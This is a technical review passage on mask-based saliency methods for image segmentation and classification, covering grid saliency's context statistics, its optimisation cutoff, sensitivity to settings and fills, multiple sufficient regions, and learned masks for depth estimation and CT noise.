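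Using a bicycle to recognise a rider isn't necessarily a harmful bias. Cordts and colleagues had their annotators label someone riding a bicycle as a "rider" and someone pushing one as a "person". A model that ignored the bicycle would have to guess the difference from the human's posture. A saliency map can show that a model depends on context, but people have to judge from the task whether that dependence is a fault.

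In one photograph, the model labelled a cyclist's legs "rider" and the upper body "person", and the bicycle was salient only for the legs. In another, it labelled the head, shoulders and arms of a pedestrian with a stroller "rider", and the saliency map for this region highlighted the stroller's handles. Hoyer and colleagues suggest that the pose of the arms and the handles' resemblance to a bicycle's handlebars may have caused the error. Both comparisons use two regions of the same photograph, so differences in scene or lighting can't explain the results. For partly hidden objects, the saliency tended to follow the object's whole outline.

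They also applied the method to COCO photographs, using DeepLabv3+ with two backbones. Water was salient for a boat. For a train, the rails were salient with the MobileNetv2 backbone but not with the more powerful Xception. They concluded that the MobileNetv2 version had learned to rely more on context. These few selected pictures show that the maps can differ between models, but they don't establish that the smaller backbone generally uses more context.

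A reviewer doubted that practitioners would be interested in grid saliency and asked how they would use it. In the published paper, Hoyer and colleagues suggest several uses as directions for future research. Developers could use it to compare architectures, or collect more training images where a model relies on misleading context, such as cows on roads. Salient regions far from an object could also reveal an adversarial patch.

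### What the rider errors can and cannot show

The Cityscapes study also compares correct predictions with mistakes. Here the request region is all pixels with a given true class and a given predicted class, such as rider pixels that the model labelled "person". The table shows each context class's share of the saliency for four of the 16 combinations.

| True class | Predicted class | Images | Bicycle (%) | Building (%) | Road (%) | Person (%) |
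|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 160 | 22 | 11 | 17 | 2 |
| Rider | Person | 67 | 10 | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| Person | Person | 217 | 3 | 22 | 12 | 5 |
| Person | Rider | 45 | 18 | 13 | 9 | 15 |

When the model recognised a rider correctly, bicycles made up 22% of the salient context and buildings 11%. When it mistook a rider for a person, bicycles made up 10% and buildings 24%. For pedestrians, the bicycle share was 3% when the model was right and 18% when it labelled them "rider". So bicycles had a larger share when the model predicted "rider", whether or not the prediction was correct.

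This pattern fits with the model using bicycles to tell riders from pedestrians, but it doesn't show that failing to use the bicycle caused the errors in the 67 images. The two groups of riders come from different sets of image regions. The riders mistaken for pedestrians may have been smaller or more blurred, or their bicycles may more often have been hidden behind a parked car or cut off at the edge of the image. Any of these differences could lead to a mistake, and some would also reduce the bicycle share.

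The shares also measure different things in the two groups. The mask highlights context that supports the predicted class, which is "rider" for the correctly labelled riders and "person" for the mislabelled ones. The 10% is therefore the bicycle's share of the support for "person". Someone investigating the error would want to know how much the bicycle contributed to the model's confidence in "rider", which the 10% doesn't measure.

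The bicycle's share can also change while its own saliency stays the same. If the bicycle has a total saliency of 22 and everything else has 78, the bicycle's share is 22%. If the saliency of everything else rises to 198, the share falls to 10%.

Poles show how the surroundings alone can produce such a pattern. Buildings made up 23% of the salient context when the model recognised a pole correctly and 57% when it labelled a pole "building". The model may have relied too heavily on the façade behind the pole. But the poles it mistakes for buildings are presumably most often those in front of buildings, so buildings would be prominent in the context whether or not the model relied on them. A dilation baseline computed separately for correct and mistaken predictions would help distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

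An individual mask is still causal evidence, because the optimiser removes and restores parts of one image and the measured change in the model's confidence results from that edit. Comparing the shares from one group of images with those from another does not provide causal evidence. To test whether bicycles decide the label, a researcher could hide the bicycle in each image of a correctly labelled rider, run the model again, and count how often "rider" becomes "person". Hoyer and colleagues made an edit of this kind for the cow on the road but report no such count for the riders.

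Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, had already used this approach on a larger scale. They removed one object at a time from images in ADE20k, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, and filled the gap with an inpainting network. They then ran UperNet, a segmentation network, on the original and edited images and compared its IoU for the remaining classes. Removing cars changed the IoU by more than a set threshold in 21% of cases for road and 22% for sidewalk. Both versions come from the same photograph, so differences between scenes can't explain the change.

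The edit itself could still be responsible, because the inpainting network may leave traces that disturb the model. Shetty and colleagues argue against this because removing an object affected only a few specific classes, whereas editing traces should affect the segmentation after every removal. They also retrained the network on images with objects removed, which reduced the two figures to 9% and 14%. On unedited photographs without cars, the retrained network's IoU rose from 0.68 to 0.72 for road and from 0.40 to 0.46 for sidewalk. This supports the view that the original network had relied on cars to distinguish road from sidewalk.

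Dreyer and colleagues used a similar edit to follow up a finding from their own saliency method. Their maps indicated that YOLOv6, a network that draws boxes around objects, was using features of dogs to detect frisbees. When they painted a dog out of one photograph, the network no longer detected the frisbee.

Shetty and colleagues used an inpainting network to remove objects, but only those that covered less than 30% of the image. They left out road, sky and other large surfaces because the network would have had to generate most of the scene, so they couldn't have tested the effect of the road under the cow. Grid saliency can hide a surface of any size, but it replaces the surface with a flat colour that the model never saw around a cow in training.

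## Spurious activations and other failures of grid saliency

Grid saliency should return the smallest context that restores a model's confidence. In the supplement to their 2019 paper, Hoyer and colleagues report that the finished mask is generally a superset of the important pixels, and that they could often shrink it further without losing much confidence. They also report that the area penalty alone does not prevent spurious activations, which are mask values that stay above zero in regions the prediction doesn't need.

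### Why the area penalty is not enough

The area penalty lowers every mask cell at the same constant rate, set by λ. The preservation loss raises cells whose content restores missing confidence. Once every pixel in the request region is back at its original confidence, this one-sided loss is zero and has no gradient, so the area penalty lowers a cell over the bicycle just as fast as a cell over the sky. When the confidence starts to fall again, the preservation loss pushes the useful cells back up.

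A cell with no effect at all should still reach zero this way. The cells that survive are mostly those with a tiny effect. In an invented example, removing one cell's content lowers the mean confidence by 0.006, and restoring it to a mask value $m$ reduces this loss to $0.006(1-m)^2$. With λ = 0.01, the optimiser minimises

$$0.006\,(1-m)^2 + 0.01\,m$$

and settles at $m = 1/6$, or about 0.17. The cell then restores 0.0018 of confidence and adds 0.0017 to the area penalty, so keeping it barely pays. The map nevertheless shows a faint patch there. Forty such cells would cover 8% of a street-scene mask with a haze that looks like evidence. Some of these small gains may also be artifacts of the kind that the 2017 classifier masks exploited.

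Gradient descent adds to the problem because it can stop at a mask that is good but not the best. In the published NeurIPS (2019) reviews, one reviewer asked whether the method would always find an optimal mask. According to the supplement, this is not guaranteed.

Fong and Vedaldi added a total variation penalty to reduce stray mask values. Hoyer and colleagues instead set every mask value of 0.2 or less to zero at each optimisation step, and report considerably less noisy and more coherent maps. Applying the cutoff during optimisation, and not just at the end, allows the values of the remaining cells to increase and compensate for what it removes.

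### The cutoff, step by step

The published settings make it possible to work out how quickly the cutoff acts. What follows is a calculation from the algorithm, not a measurement by Hoyer and colleagues, and it assumes that the area penalty sums over the cells of the coarse mask. Their optimiser is gradient descent with a momentum of 0.5, which means that each update carries over half of the previous one:

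$$v_t = 0.5\,v_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad m_t = m_{t-1} - \eta\,v_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a cell that doesn't affect the confidence, the gradient is always λ, so $v$ approaches 2λ and the cell's value falls by $2\eta\lambda$ per step. This is 0.02 for both the synthetic images ($2 \times 0.2 \times 0.05$) and the street scenes ($2 \times 1 \times 0.01$).

All cells start at 0.5. An irrelevant cell takes about 15 steps to fall to 0.2 (16 allowing for the slower start, before momentum builds up), where the cutoff removes it. Without the cutoff, it would reach zero after about 26 steps, well within the 100 steps of a synthetic run or the 80 of a street-scene run. The cutoff therefore makes little difference to irrelevant cells, but it removes cells like the one in the example, which would otherwise stay at 0.17 indefinitely.

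The assumption that the penalty sums over the mask's cells before enlargement seems safe. If it averaged over the 512 cells of a street-scene mask, an irrelevant cell's value would fall by only about 0.003 in a whole run. If it summed over every pixel of the enlarged mask, the first step would wipe out the mask.

A cell at zero comes back only if a single update lifts it above 0.2, because the cutoff resets anything smaller. For street scenes, with momentum fully built up, this requires confidence to rise at a rate of about 0.1 per unit of mask value, while a cell still above the cutoff needs a rate of only 0.01 to stay there. For the synthetic images, the two rates are 0.5 and 0.05.

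Early errors therefore tend to be permanent. This is a problem when context still works even when it is faint. Suppose the model stays fully confident while the surroundings fade from half strength to just above 0.2. The preservation loss stays at zero, all cells fall together, and step 16 deletes them all. The confidence drops only after that, and only cells with a strong individual effect can return. If the model recognises a bicycle from its frame and wheels together, but from neither alone, restoring one cell at a time has little effect and the bicycle may stay out of the map.

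The cutoff also leaves no values between 0 and 0.2 in a finished coarse mask, so weak context looks the same as irrelevant context. It doesn't make the mask minimal either, since an unneeded cell at 0.5 can remain if other cells depend on it. Hasany and colleagues later addressed this problem by growing a region until it was sufficient and then pruning it.

### Object borders and background colours

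A mask may follow an object's outline because of how the model handles the object's edge. Putting the object on a plain background changes what surrounds the pixels along its edge, which can lower the model's confidence at those pixels even if it easily recognises the object. Restoring a thin strip of the original surroundings brings that confidence back up, so the map shows the strip as context.

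Hoyer and colleagues therefore erode the request region with a 3 by 3 kernel, which removes a rim one pixel wide. A square object of 100 by 100 pixels loses 4% of its area, and one of 25 by 25 pixels loses 15%. One pixel may be too little in a street scene, where a cut edge could disturb predictions further inside the object. Their parameter sweeps don't vary the kernel, so it is hard to tell whether the outlines they saw around partly hidden objects reflect real use of context or a leftover border effect.

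The background colour can also hurt the segmentation, because an object of similar brightness fades into it. For each synthetic image, Hoyer and colleagues tried five greys from black to white and kept the one with the lowest loss for an empty mask, which is the one on which the object is easiest to recognise alone. If the original confidence is 0.90 and the object alone reaches 0.60 on grey and 0.82 on black, the method uses black. The context can then restore only 0.08 of confidence instead of 0.30, so choosing the background this way improves contrast but also makes small and empty masks more likely.

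### Objects smaller than a mask cell

A mask of 16 by 32 cells over a full Cityscapes image has cells of 64 by 64 pixels (4,096 pixels each). Hoyer and colleagues don't state the input size, but it was probably the full image, because their comparison band of 400,000 pixels would fill three quarters of a half-size image, which is too much to count as an object's immediate surroundings. An object of 625 pixels covers only 15% of one cell, so the optimiser can't keep the bicycle next to it without also keeping everything else in the cell.

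This distorts any count of context classes. Suppose a cell contains 625 pixels of rider, 500 of bicycle and 2,971 of road, and the only context the model uses is the bicycle. The optimiser keeps the whole cell, so 86% of the context counted in it is road and 14% is bicycle. Enlarging the mask adds to the distortion because bilinear interpolation spreads each cell's value into its neighbours.

Hoyer and colleagues noticed that small objects added a lot of noise to their class statistics. For the main statistics, they removed every connected piece of a predicted object with fewer than 10,000 pixels (about two and a half mask cells). The pieces were typically much smaller and more fragmented in the comparison of correct and mistaken predictions, so they lowered the limit to 625 pixels there. That comparison therefore includes objects whose maps they had considered too noisy for the main statistics.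 A finer mask would separate the bicycle from the road, but it would also let the optimiser produce more artifacts, which is why the mask is coarse.

### Empty masks and failed runs

An empty mask can be correct, because some objects need no context. But the optimiser also produces one when the context is useful but takes up too much area. Suppose hiding the background of a synthetic image lowers the confidence by 0.30, and restoring it takes seven full cells. At λ = 0.05, those cells add 0.35 to the loss, so the empty mask has the lower loss even though the model uses the background. After each synthetic run, Hoyer and colleagues compare the optimised mask with an empty one and keep whichever has the lower loss. This catches runs that got stuck with surplus cells, but it doesn't distinguish objects that need no context from those that need a lot. Readers therefore need to see the preservation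 loss next to the map, since it is close to zero when no context is needed and 0.30 in the example above.

For street scenes, they use the preservation loss to detect failed runs and discard any result with a loss above 0.1. They interpret a loss of 0.1 as restoring at least 90% of the original confidence, but that holds only if the confidence started near 1. If it started at 0.5, a loss of 0.1 leaves 0.4, or 80%, and if it started at 0.3, 67% remains. Mistaken predictions probably start with lower confidence on average than correct ones, which would make the limit more lenient for them.

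### Context that counts against a label

Grid saliency does not detect evidence against a class, so a class's saliency maps can look normal even when the model segments that class badly, as with the fours in the model biased towards nines.

Requesting a saliency map for the rival class partly solves this problem. If the model partly labels a four as "nine", a map for "nine" over the same pixels would show the texture that supports the wrong label. But the user has to guess the rival class, and context that makes the model unsure among many classes would still be hard to find.

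Measuring changes in both directions avoids having to guess the direction of the change. Shetty and colleagues removed whole objects from photographs and used the absolute change in IoU, so their figures include removals that improved the segmentation but don't distinguish them from harmful ones.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models*, keep the sign of each patch's effect on the segmentation score. They replace one 8-by-8-pixel patch at a time with patches from other images in the dataset, and average the change in a chosen region's Dice score over 50 replacements. The original patch was helping if the score falls and doing harm if it rises. They applied this to 12 segmentation models on two datasets, one of skin lesions and one of retinal blood vessels. For a U-Net on skin lesions, 14.5% of patches helped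 and 14.8% did harm. Harmful patches outnumbered helpful ones in 11 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

Some of this balance may be due to chance. The method drops a patch as irrelevant only if each of three trial replacements changes the score by less than 0.02. It classes every other patch as helpful or harmful by the sign of its average effect, however small, so patches without a consistent effect would split about evenly between the two groups. The largest effects are more informative. On the retinal images, the most helpful patch had a stronger effect than the most harmful one for all 12 models, but on the skin images the reverse was true for four of them. Harmful context therefore seems to matter in some models, though less generally than the patch counts suggest. Jiang and colleagues also caution that a patch that harms one region may help another.

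### What filtering does to the evidence

The street-scene statistics include only images with a sufficiently large object of the requested class, a non-empty mask, and a preservation loss of 0.1 or less. The table shows how many of the 500 validation images meet these criteria.

| Requested class | Images left | Share of the 500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 249 | 49.8 |
| Pole | 162 | 32.4 |
| Bicycle | 105 | 21.0 |
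| Traffic sign | 81 | 16.2 |
| Person | 45 | 9.0 |
| Rider | 39 | 7.8 |
| Motorcycle | 16 | 3.2 |

The 461 images missing for riders are not all failures, since many street scenes contain no rider. Hoyer and colleagues don't break the exclusions down by reason, although the reasons bias the result in different directions. Dropping empty masks removes the objects that seem to need context least, which makes the model look more dependent on context than it is. Dropping failed runs may hide dependence by removing objects that need more context than the area penalty allows. Shetty and colleagues cite studies in which context helped people recognise objects in low-resolution images. If networks resemble people in this way, dropping small objects probably hides dependence too.

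The statistics therefore support only the claim that, among large riders whose masks were neither empty nor discarded, bicycles made up more of the salient context than of the surrounding band. They can't show how often the model relies on context, or whether it does so more for riders than for cars. Even the bicycle comparison may cover different sets of objects, because the only stated restriction on the band is the size limit, so the band may also include the surroundings of objects with empty masks.

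The figures for motorcycles are the least reliable because they come from only 16 images. The shares are calculated from saliency summed over all images, so images with large salient areas count for more. If 15 of the images each had a total saliency of 10,000 and the last had 150,000, that one image would account for half the result. The rarer mistakes in the error study have the same problem, with only 8 images of cars mislabelled "motorcycle" and 9 of motorcycles mislabelled "car".

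Lowering the size limit for that study raised the number of images with correctly labelled riders to 160, about four times the number in the main statistics. Most of those images therefore likely contain only riders below the original limit, for which a single cell can cover bicycle, road and wall together. The difference in bicycle share between correctly labelled riders and riders mistaken for pedestrians comes from such maps. If the mistaken riders are smaller on average, the coarse cells alone could produce part of that difference. Comparing riders of similar size would test this but leave even fewer images.

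## How much a learned mask depends on its settings (2019 to 2026)

Mask cell size and the weight λ affect what a learned mask shows. Choices that seem purely technical, such as the number of optimiser steps or the starting mask, can matter as much. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured this in *SAM* for the 2017 mask method and six other attribution methods.

### Changing one setting at a time

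The experiments used 1,735 ImageNet images that all four classifiers tested had labelled correctly. The classifiers were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a robust version of each. The robust versions come from adversarial training, which slightly alters each training image to mislead the network as much as possible and trains the network to give the right label anyway. This makes a classifier less sensitive to small pixel changes but also less accurate. ResNet-50 labels 75.6% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, and its robust version labels 56.3% correctly.

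For each image, Bansal and colleagues made a reference map with one value of a setting, usually the default, and compared it with maps made with other values. They used three similarity measures, each equal to 1 for identical maps. Spearman correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels, and SSIM (the structural similarity index) compares local brightness, contrast and structure. The third measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe the edges in each map.

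The table gives the average SSIM for four of the seven methods. It omits the plain gradient and gradient times input, which have no settings to vary, and Integrated Gradients, because the experiments with it served another purpose. LIME hides random groups of small image segments and estimates each segment's effect from the resulting scores.

| Method and setting varied | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
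|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of noisy copies | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion, patch of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Occlusion, patch one pixel larger or smaller | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 2017 mask, random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

For the last row, they replaced the usual circular starting mask with random ones, arguing that the circle favours the centre of the image, where ImageNet objects tend to be. They compared the mask from one random start with the masks from four others. Two masks can differ greatly and still have an SSIM of 0.72, because small masks in different places match wherever both are blank.

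They also changed the maximum blur radius from 10 to 5 or 30 and the number of steps from 300 to 10, 150 or 450. They plotted the average similarities for these two settings but did not give the values. When the number of steps changed, masks for the robust classifiers were 1.4 times as consistent under SSIM as masks for the ordinary ones. They were also more consistent under SSIM and Spearman correlation when the blur radius changed. More blur scattered the masks for the ordinary ResNet-50 but made those for the robust version smoother and more compact, so comparing the two classifiers could give different results at a radius of 5 than at 30.

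### Why robust classifiers gave steadier masks

For one photograph of a studio couch, the mask for the robust ResNet-50 settled after about 10 steps, but the mask for the ordinary ResNet-50 never settled. It looked stable at steps 209, 379 and 409 but noisy at steps 289 and 309, on either side of the default of 300, and again at steps 319 and 449. The loss also oscillated.

The likely reason is that the optimiser follows the classifier's gradient. In an ordinary classifier, this gradient changes erratically between nearly identical images, and fine artificial patterns can lower the score. Adversarial training removes many of these patterns. When Bansal and colleagues added noise to images, the rank correlation between the gradient maps of the original and noisy images was about 36 times as high for robust classifiers as for ordinary ones. Occlusion uses no gradient, and its maps were not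 consistently more stable for robust classifiers. With large changes in patch size, they were less stable for the robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one.

A robust classifier can't replace an ordinary one, because the two may use different evidence. Steadier maps aren't necessarily more faithful either, since *EvalAttAI* (2023) notes that consistency does not show how important the marked pixels are to the model. Smoothing can also hide differences between models. Averaging a larger number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad made the ordinary ResNet-50's maps up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust version's plain gradient maps, although neither network had changed.

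No one appears to have repeated these tests of the 2017 mask on vision transformers or other newer classifiers. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) covers transformers, but with five other attribution methods. It is therefore unknown how much learned masks for current models depend on their settings.

### Why averages can look stable

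Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the random seed affected the masks' accuracy. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the average localisation error was 0.27, and the standard deviation of each image's error across seeds averaged 0.19. If each image is scored only as right or wrong, this spread means that between a third and a half of the images were right on some of the five seeds and wrong on others.

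Changes in individual maps from one seed to another would barely affect the average error over the dataset. If these changes are independent between images, the average over 1,735 images would have a standard deviation across seeds of less than one percentage point, because maps that get worse offset maps that get better. Comparing only averages would therefore hide the seed's effect on individual maps.

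Averages reveal settings that make most maps worse at once. The insertion score measures how quickly a classifier recovers its confidence as the top-ranked pixels are added back to a blank image. The average score varied 74 times as much with the number of steps, and 16.6 times as much with the blur radius, as it did with the seed. The runs that stopped after 10 steps probably account for much of the 74-fold difference.

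*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) reports that its method's insertion and deletion scores hardly change across three random seeds, and concludes that the method is robust to randomness. The stable scores support a claim about performance, but individual maps could still differ from seed to seed.

### Grid saliency's own sweep

Hoyer and colleagues tested grid saliency on their synthetic digits, varying λ, the learning rate and the initial mask value around their chosen settings. They measured how well the maps detected the planted bias (CBD) and located it (CBL). Performance was similar over a broad range and mostly declined smoothly outside it. A higher λ produced smaller regions, which located the bias better but detected it less clearly.

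This doesn't contradict the 2020 results, because each plotted value is an average over five digits, five textures and three versions of the training data, and an average can stay the same while individual maps change. For example, if two maps have CBL values of 1.0 and 0.8 under one setting and 0.8 and 1.0 under another, both maps have changed but the average is still 0.9.

The two measures would also miss many changes in a single map, because neither depends on where in the biased half the saliency lies. If the digit covers none of the cells involved, a mask that keeps two cells at the left of that half scores the same as one that keeps two at the right, even though the masks don't overlap. The sweep therefore shows that the method finds the biased half under many settings, but not that it returns the same mask.

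Hoyer and colleagues didn't vary the fill or the mask's resolution in this sweep, and they ran it only on synthetic images, so it provides little evidence about the street scenes. Every mask starts at a uniform 0.5, so random seeds aren't an issue in the same way. Running the method twice should give practically the same map, but that agreement would show only that both runs had the same starting point.

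### When the optimiser stops at a bad moment

Two masks for the same image and model can differ because the optimiser stopped at a poor solution, which is clearly an error. They can also differ without a clear error, either because a different fill for the masked pixels changes what the mask measures or because several regions are each enough for the prediction.

The couch photograph is an example of this. More steps alone wouldn't fix it, since the mask was stable at step 409 and noisy again at step 449. If the loss is still swinging at the end of a run, the mask is still changing, and the final one depends on where the run happened to stop. Keeping the mask with the lowest loss in the whole run would make the result depend less on the last step, although random image shifts make the loss noisy.

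For methods that average random masks, *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports that maps from different seeds become more alike as the number of masks grows. Longer optimization doesn't guarantee this for a learned mask, because the mask may just settle more firmly in the solution nearest its starting point.

### When the fill changes the question

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested the effect of the fill on explanations of flood maps. They trained a U-Net to label each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background, using about 450 labelled images from Sen1Floods11, a dataset covering eleven floods. They hid one patch at a time and measured the average change in water probability over the area the model had labelled as water, excluding the hidden patch. A positive score means hiding the patch lowered the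 probability, so the patch had supported the prediction.

They compared squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, with and without overlap, and irregular segments of similar size that follow outlines in the image. Larger patches gave larger scores but mixed the effects of different structures, so a narrow river could score differently in a large square than in a segment that followed its banks.

They also tried five fills: the lowest value in the image channel, the average background value, a random value typical of the surroundings, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels, shuffled. The choice of fill could reverse the sign of the explanation. The table shows the typical pattern for a group of images with wide rivers and large stretches of water.

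| Fill | Score of water patches | Score of background patches |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | mostly positive | positive, generally higher |
| Average background value | positive | negative |
| Shuffled pixels | negative | positive |

These maps don't use a learned mask, so an unstable optimiser can't explain the reversal. Each fill tests something different. Water returns little radar signal, so filling land with the lowest value makes it look like water, while filling a river with the average background value makes it look like land. Shuffling keeps the brightness values but destroys their arrangement, so it mainly tests whether the model needs continuous boundaries.

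Filling with random local values or with patches from other images gave results close to those from filling with the average background value. Schlegel and Hänsch explain that most of the random draws were also background. Agreement between fills is therefore weak evidence when the fills are similar.

They measured disagreement by plotting relevance against distance from the water's edge rather than with a single agreement score. They also removed patches in the order each map ranked them and tracked the Dice score of the water prediction on 44 test images. When a map ranked water first, the score usually dropped sharply early on. With the average background value, it fell to about 0.3 after 30% of removals in the group with wide rivers and after 10% in images with tiny spots of water. The score stayed high for longer when a map ranked background first. They concluded that maps ranking water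 first better fit the model's reasoning.

The test's design partly causes that result. According to the printed formula, the Dice score covers the area that the model had labelled as water, including pixels already removed. Removing water pixels replaces them with average background, so the score falls even if the rest of the flood map doesn't change. The relevance maps exclude this direct effect. The reversals between fills are the stronger finding, though they come from one network and one kind of image.

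A learned mask also depends on the fill, because the fill is part of the function that the optimiser minimises. In the 2020 experiments, for example, a blur radius of 5 removes fine texture, while a radius of 30 also removes larger shapes. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) reviews desirable properties and says that explanations should ideally be insensitive to their settings, including the baseline, which plays the role of the fill. This is reasonable for the random seed or the number of steps, but two fills that remove different information can correctly give different answers. The statement of the result should therefore include the fill, as in "this region matters when blur replaces it".

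### When several regions are each enough

A model may recognise an object from any one of several parts. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for such parts by dividing each image into 49 patches and looking for minimal sufficient explanations. They defined these as sets of patches that give the classifier at least 90% of its original confidence when only those patches are kept, and that contain no smaller set that does the same.

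There are too many combinations of patches to try them all, so the method uses beam search. It starts from the patches that an ordinary saliency map ranks highest, adds one patch at a time to each, and keeps only the best-scoring combinations at every step. About 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images had a sufficient set of at most ten patches, roughly a fifth of the image. At that size, Grad-CAM and the learned-mask method I-GOS explained only about half the images.

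The published tables conflict on how often an image has several such sets. In one, the widest search finds an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sets per image, and two is the most common number. In the other, 79% of images have only one set, and about 18% have two or more. Even at the lower rate, a single map leaves out an alternative for nearly one image in five.

Preservation masks learned from different seeds can disagree and still both be correct. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird either from its head or from its wing and tail together. One run may keep the head and another the wing and tail. These masks don't overlap, so they would count as a failure under a similarity score, even though each keeps enough of the bird for the classifier to recognise it. Averaging them would give a faint mask over the whole bird and hide the fact that the classifier can use either region alone.

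Deletion masks can differ too. To make the prediction collapse, a mask must remove the head and also break up the pair of wing and tail, which it can do by removing either one. Some of the variation Bansal and colleagues found in deletion masks may be of this kind. Some of it probably isn't, because masks from different seeds also varied in how well they did on the deletion test. The published results don't separate the two kinds of variation.

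Grid saliency's synthetic images are another likely case, because several patches of the bias texture may be equally useful. If a mask shows only one patch, the others may still be relevant.

Showing people the alternative sufficient sets can help them predict how a classifier will respond. Shitole and colleagues arranged the sets in a graph that also shows how confidence changes when individual patches are removed. In a study with 100 participants, people saw two partly hidden versions of an image and guessed which one the classifier would score higher. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that the graphs raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, while Grad-CAM and I-GOS heatmaps did not improve it significantly compared with no explanation.

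*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) extends the search to transformers. It removes patches one by one from each sufficient set and counts how many of the smaller sets keep at least half the confidence. The higher the count, the less the model depends on having all the parts together.

In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) used several sufficient sets per image to describe a whole class. They built the sets from irregular segments, with blur as the fill, and matched each segment to a part name such as "head" or "wing". They then repeatedly chose the combination of parts that covered the most images not yet covered. The result is a list of alternative rules, such as head and wing in some images and head and beak in others. Its accuracy depends on the part names, which were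 about 84% correct on average across 158 classes.

### What to vary before trusting one mask

A user can tell these causes apart with extra runs. These should start from several random masks as well as the default one, and the user should save each mask at, for example, 150, 300 and 450 steps. The user should also try different kinds of fill, such as blur and a constant colour. Five starts with two fills make ten runs, or 4,500 steps at 450 steps each, compared with 300 for a single default mask. The user should also halve and double λ to see which regions depend on it.

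When two masks disagree under the same fill, the user should threshold each one so that every pixel is either kept or removed, then test it again on the model. If one preservation mask keeps 90% of the original confidence and the other keeps 60%, the second is probably a failed run. If both keep 90%, the image has at least two sufficient regions, and the user should show both. For segmentation, the test should measure confidence over the request region and keep the object visible, as grid saliency does.

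The report should give the fill, λ, the mask's resolution, the starting masks and the number of steps, along with the mask's area and the confidence it preserves. It should also show the spread for individual images, using more than one similarity measure because measures can disagree. In the tests with randomised weights in *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME's maps kept a HOG similarity of about 0.86 on two classifiers despite a low rank correlation, because LIME draws its segments from the image and their outlines stay the same. A coarse mask grid could similarly make two masks look alike in structure even when they select different regions.

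## Later mask methods for segmentation and depth (2019 to 2026)

Grid saliency optimises a new mask for every request, so each map depends on the result of a single short optimisation run. Dabkowski and Gal had avoided this for classifiers by training a network to predict masks, and two groups later did the same for models with an output at every pixel. MiSuRe (Hasany and colleagues, 2024) again optimises one mask per image, but with a different starting mask and a much finer grid.

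### Predicting masks for depth maps

Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, studied networks that estimate the distance to every visible point from a single photograph. They trained a second network $G$ to find the fewest pixels from which a frozen depth network $N$ still produces nearly the same depth map:

$$\min_{G} \; l_{\text{dif}}\big(N(I),\, N(I \circ G(I))\big) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\,\|G(I)\|_1$$

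Here $I$ is the image, $G(I)$ is the mask and $n$ is the number of pixels. The term $l_{\text{dif}}$ sums differences in depth, depth gradients and surface orientation. The objective has no request region, so the mask explains the whole depth map.

Optimising the mask directly, without $G$, gave noisy results. Hu and colleagues also report that Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method worked on VGG networks but was unstable on newer ones such as ResNets. A deletion version of Hu and colleagues' objective did not produce useful results.

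The table shows the trade-off on 654 indoor test images. The binary mask keeps only pixels whose soft mask value exceeds 0.025.

| λ | Pixels kept (%) | Depth error, soft mask | Depth error, binary mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 100 | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| 1 | 92.0 | 0.605 | 0.568 |
| 3 | 58.9 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| 5 | 36.1 | 0.740 | 0.758 |
| 6 | 21.5 | 0.772 | 0.882 |

At λ = 5, the setting Hu and colleagues used for their maps, the error is 37% higher with the binary mask than with the full image. Their conclusion that the network can infer depth from sparse pixels with similar accuracy is somewhat overstated at this setting.

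Oddly, the depth map gets worse in the last row, even though the binary mask restores nearly everything in the soft mask to full strength. The binary mask's hard edges may disturb the depth network, or the soft mask's grey levels may carry information of their own. $G$ takes the whole image as input, and its training rewards only an accurate depth map and a small mask, so it could learn to encode depth cues in the mask. The paper doesn't test for this.

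The masks included some edges and left out others, regardless of how strong the edges were. In one street scene, the mask included a guard rail but not the equally sharp white line on the road. Depth estimates were less accurate when an ordinary edge map replaced the learned mask. Small objects appeared as filled shapes, which might mean that the network recognises them and uses their size to judge distance.

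In the outdoor scenes, the masks almost always highlighted the area around the vanishing point. Hu and colleagues suggest either that vanishing points are a natural cue to the geometry of a scene, or that distant points produce large errors and so receive more weight in training. The second explanation also applies to $G$, because its loss also measures absolute differences in depth. The highlight could therefore come partly from how they trained $G$.

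Masks for four different depth networks looked much alike, which the paper took as a sign that the method is stable. But all the mask predictors had the same architecture and pretraining, which could also make the masks similar.

### Predicting tolerable noise in CT scans

Koker, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2021), in *U-Noise*, trained a small U-Net to predict how much noise each pixel of a CT scan can take before a frozen pancreas-segmentation model $U$ suffers. If $B$ is the predicted noise level, between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, the altered scan and the loss are

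$$x' = x + \big(\sigma_{\min} + B\,(\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min})\big)\,\varepsilon, \qquad L = \text{CE}\big(y,\, U(x')\big) - \lambda \log B$$

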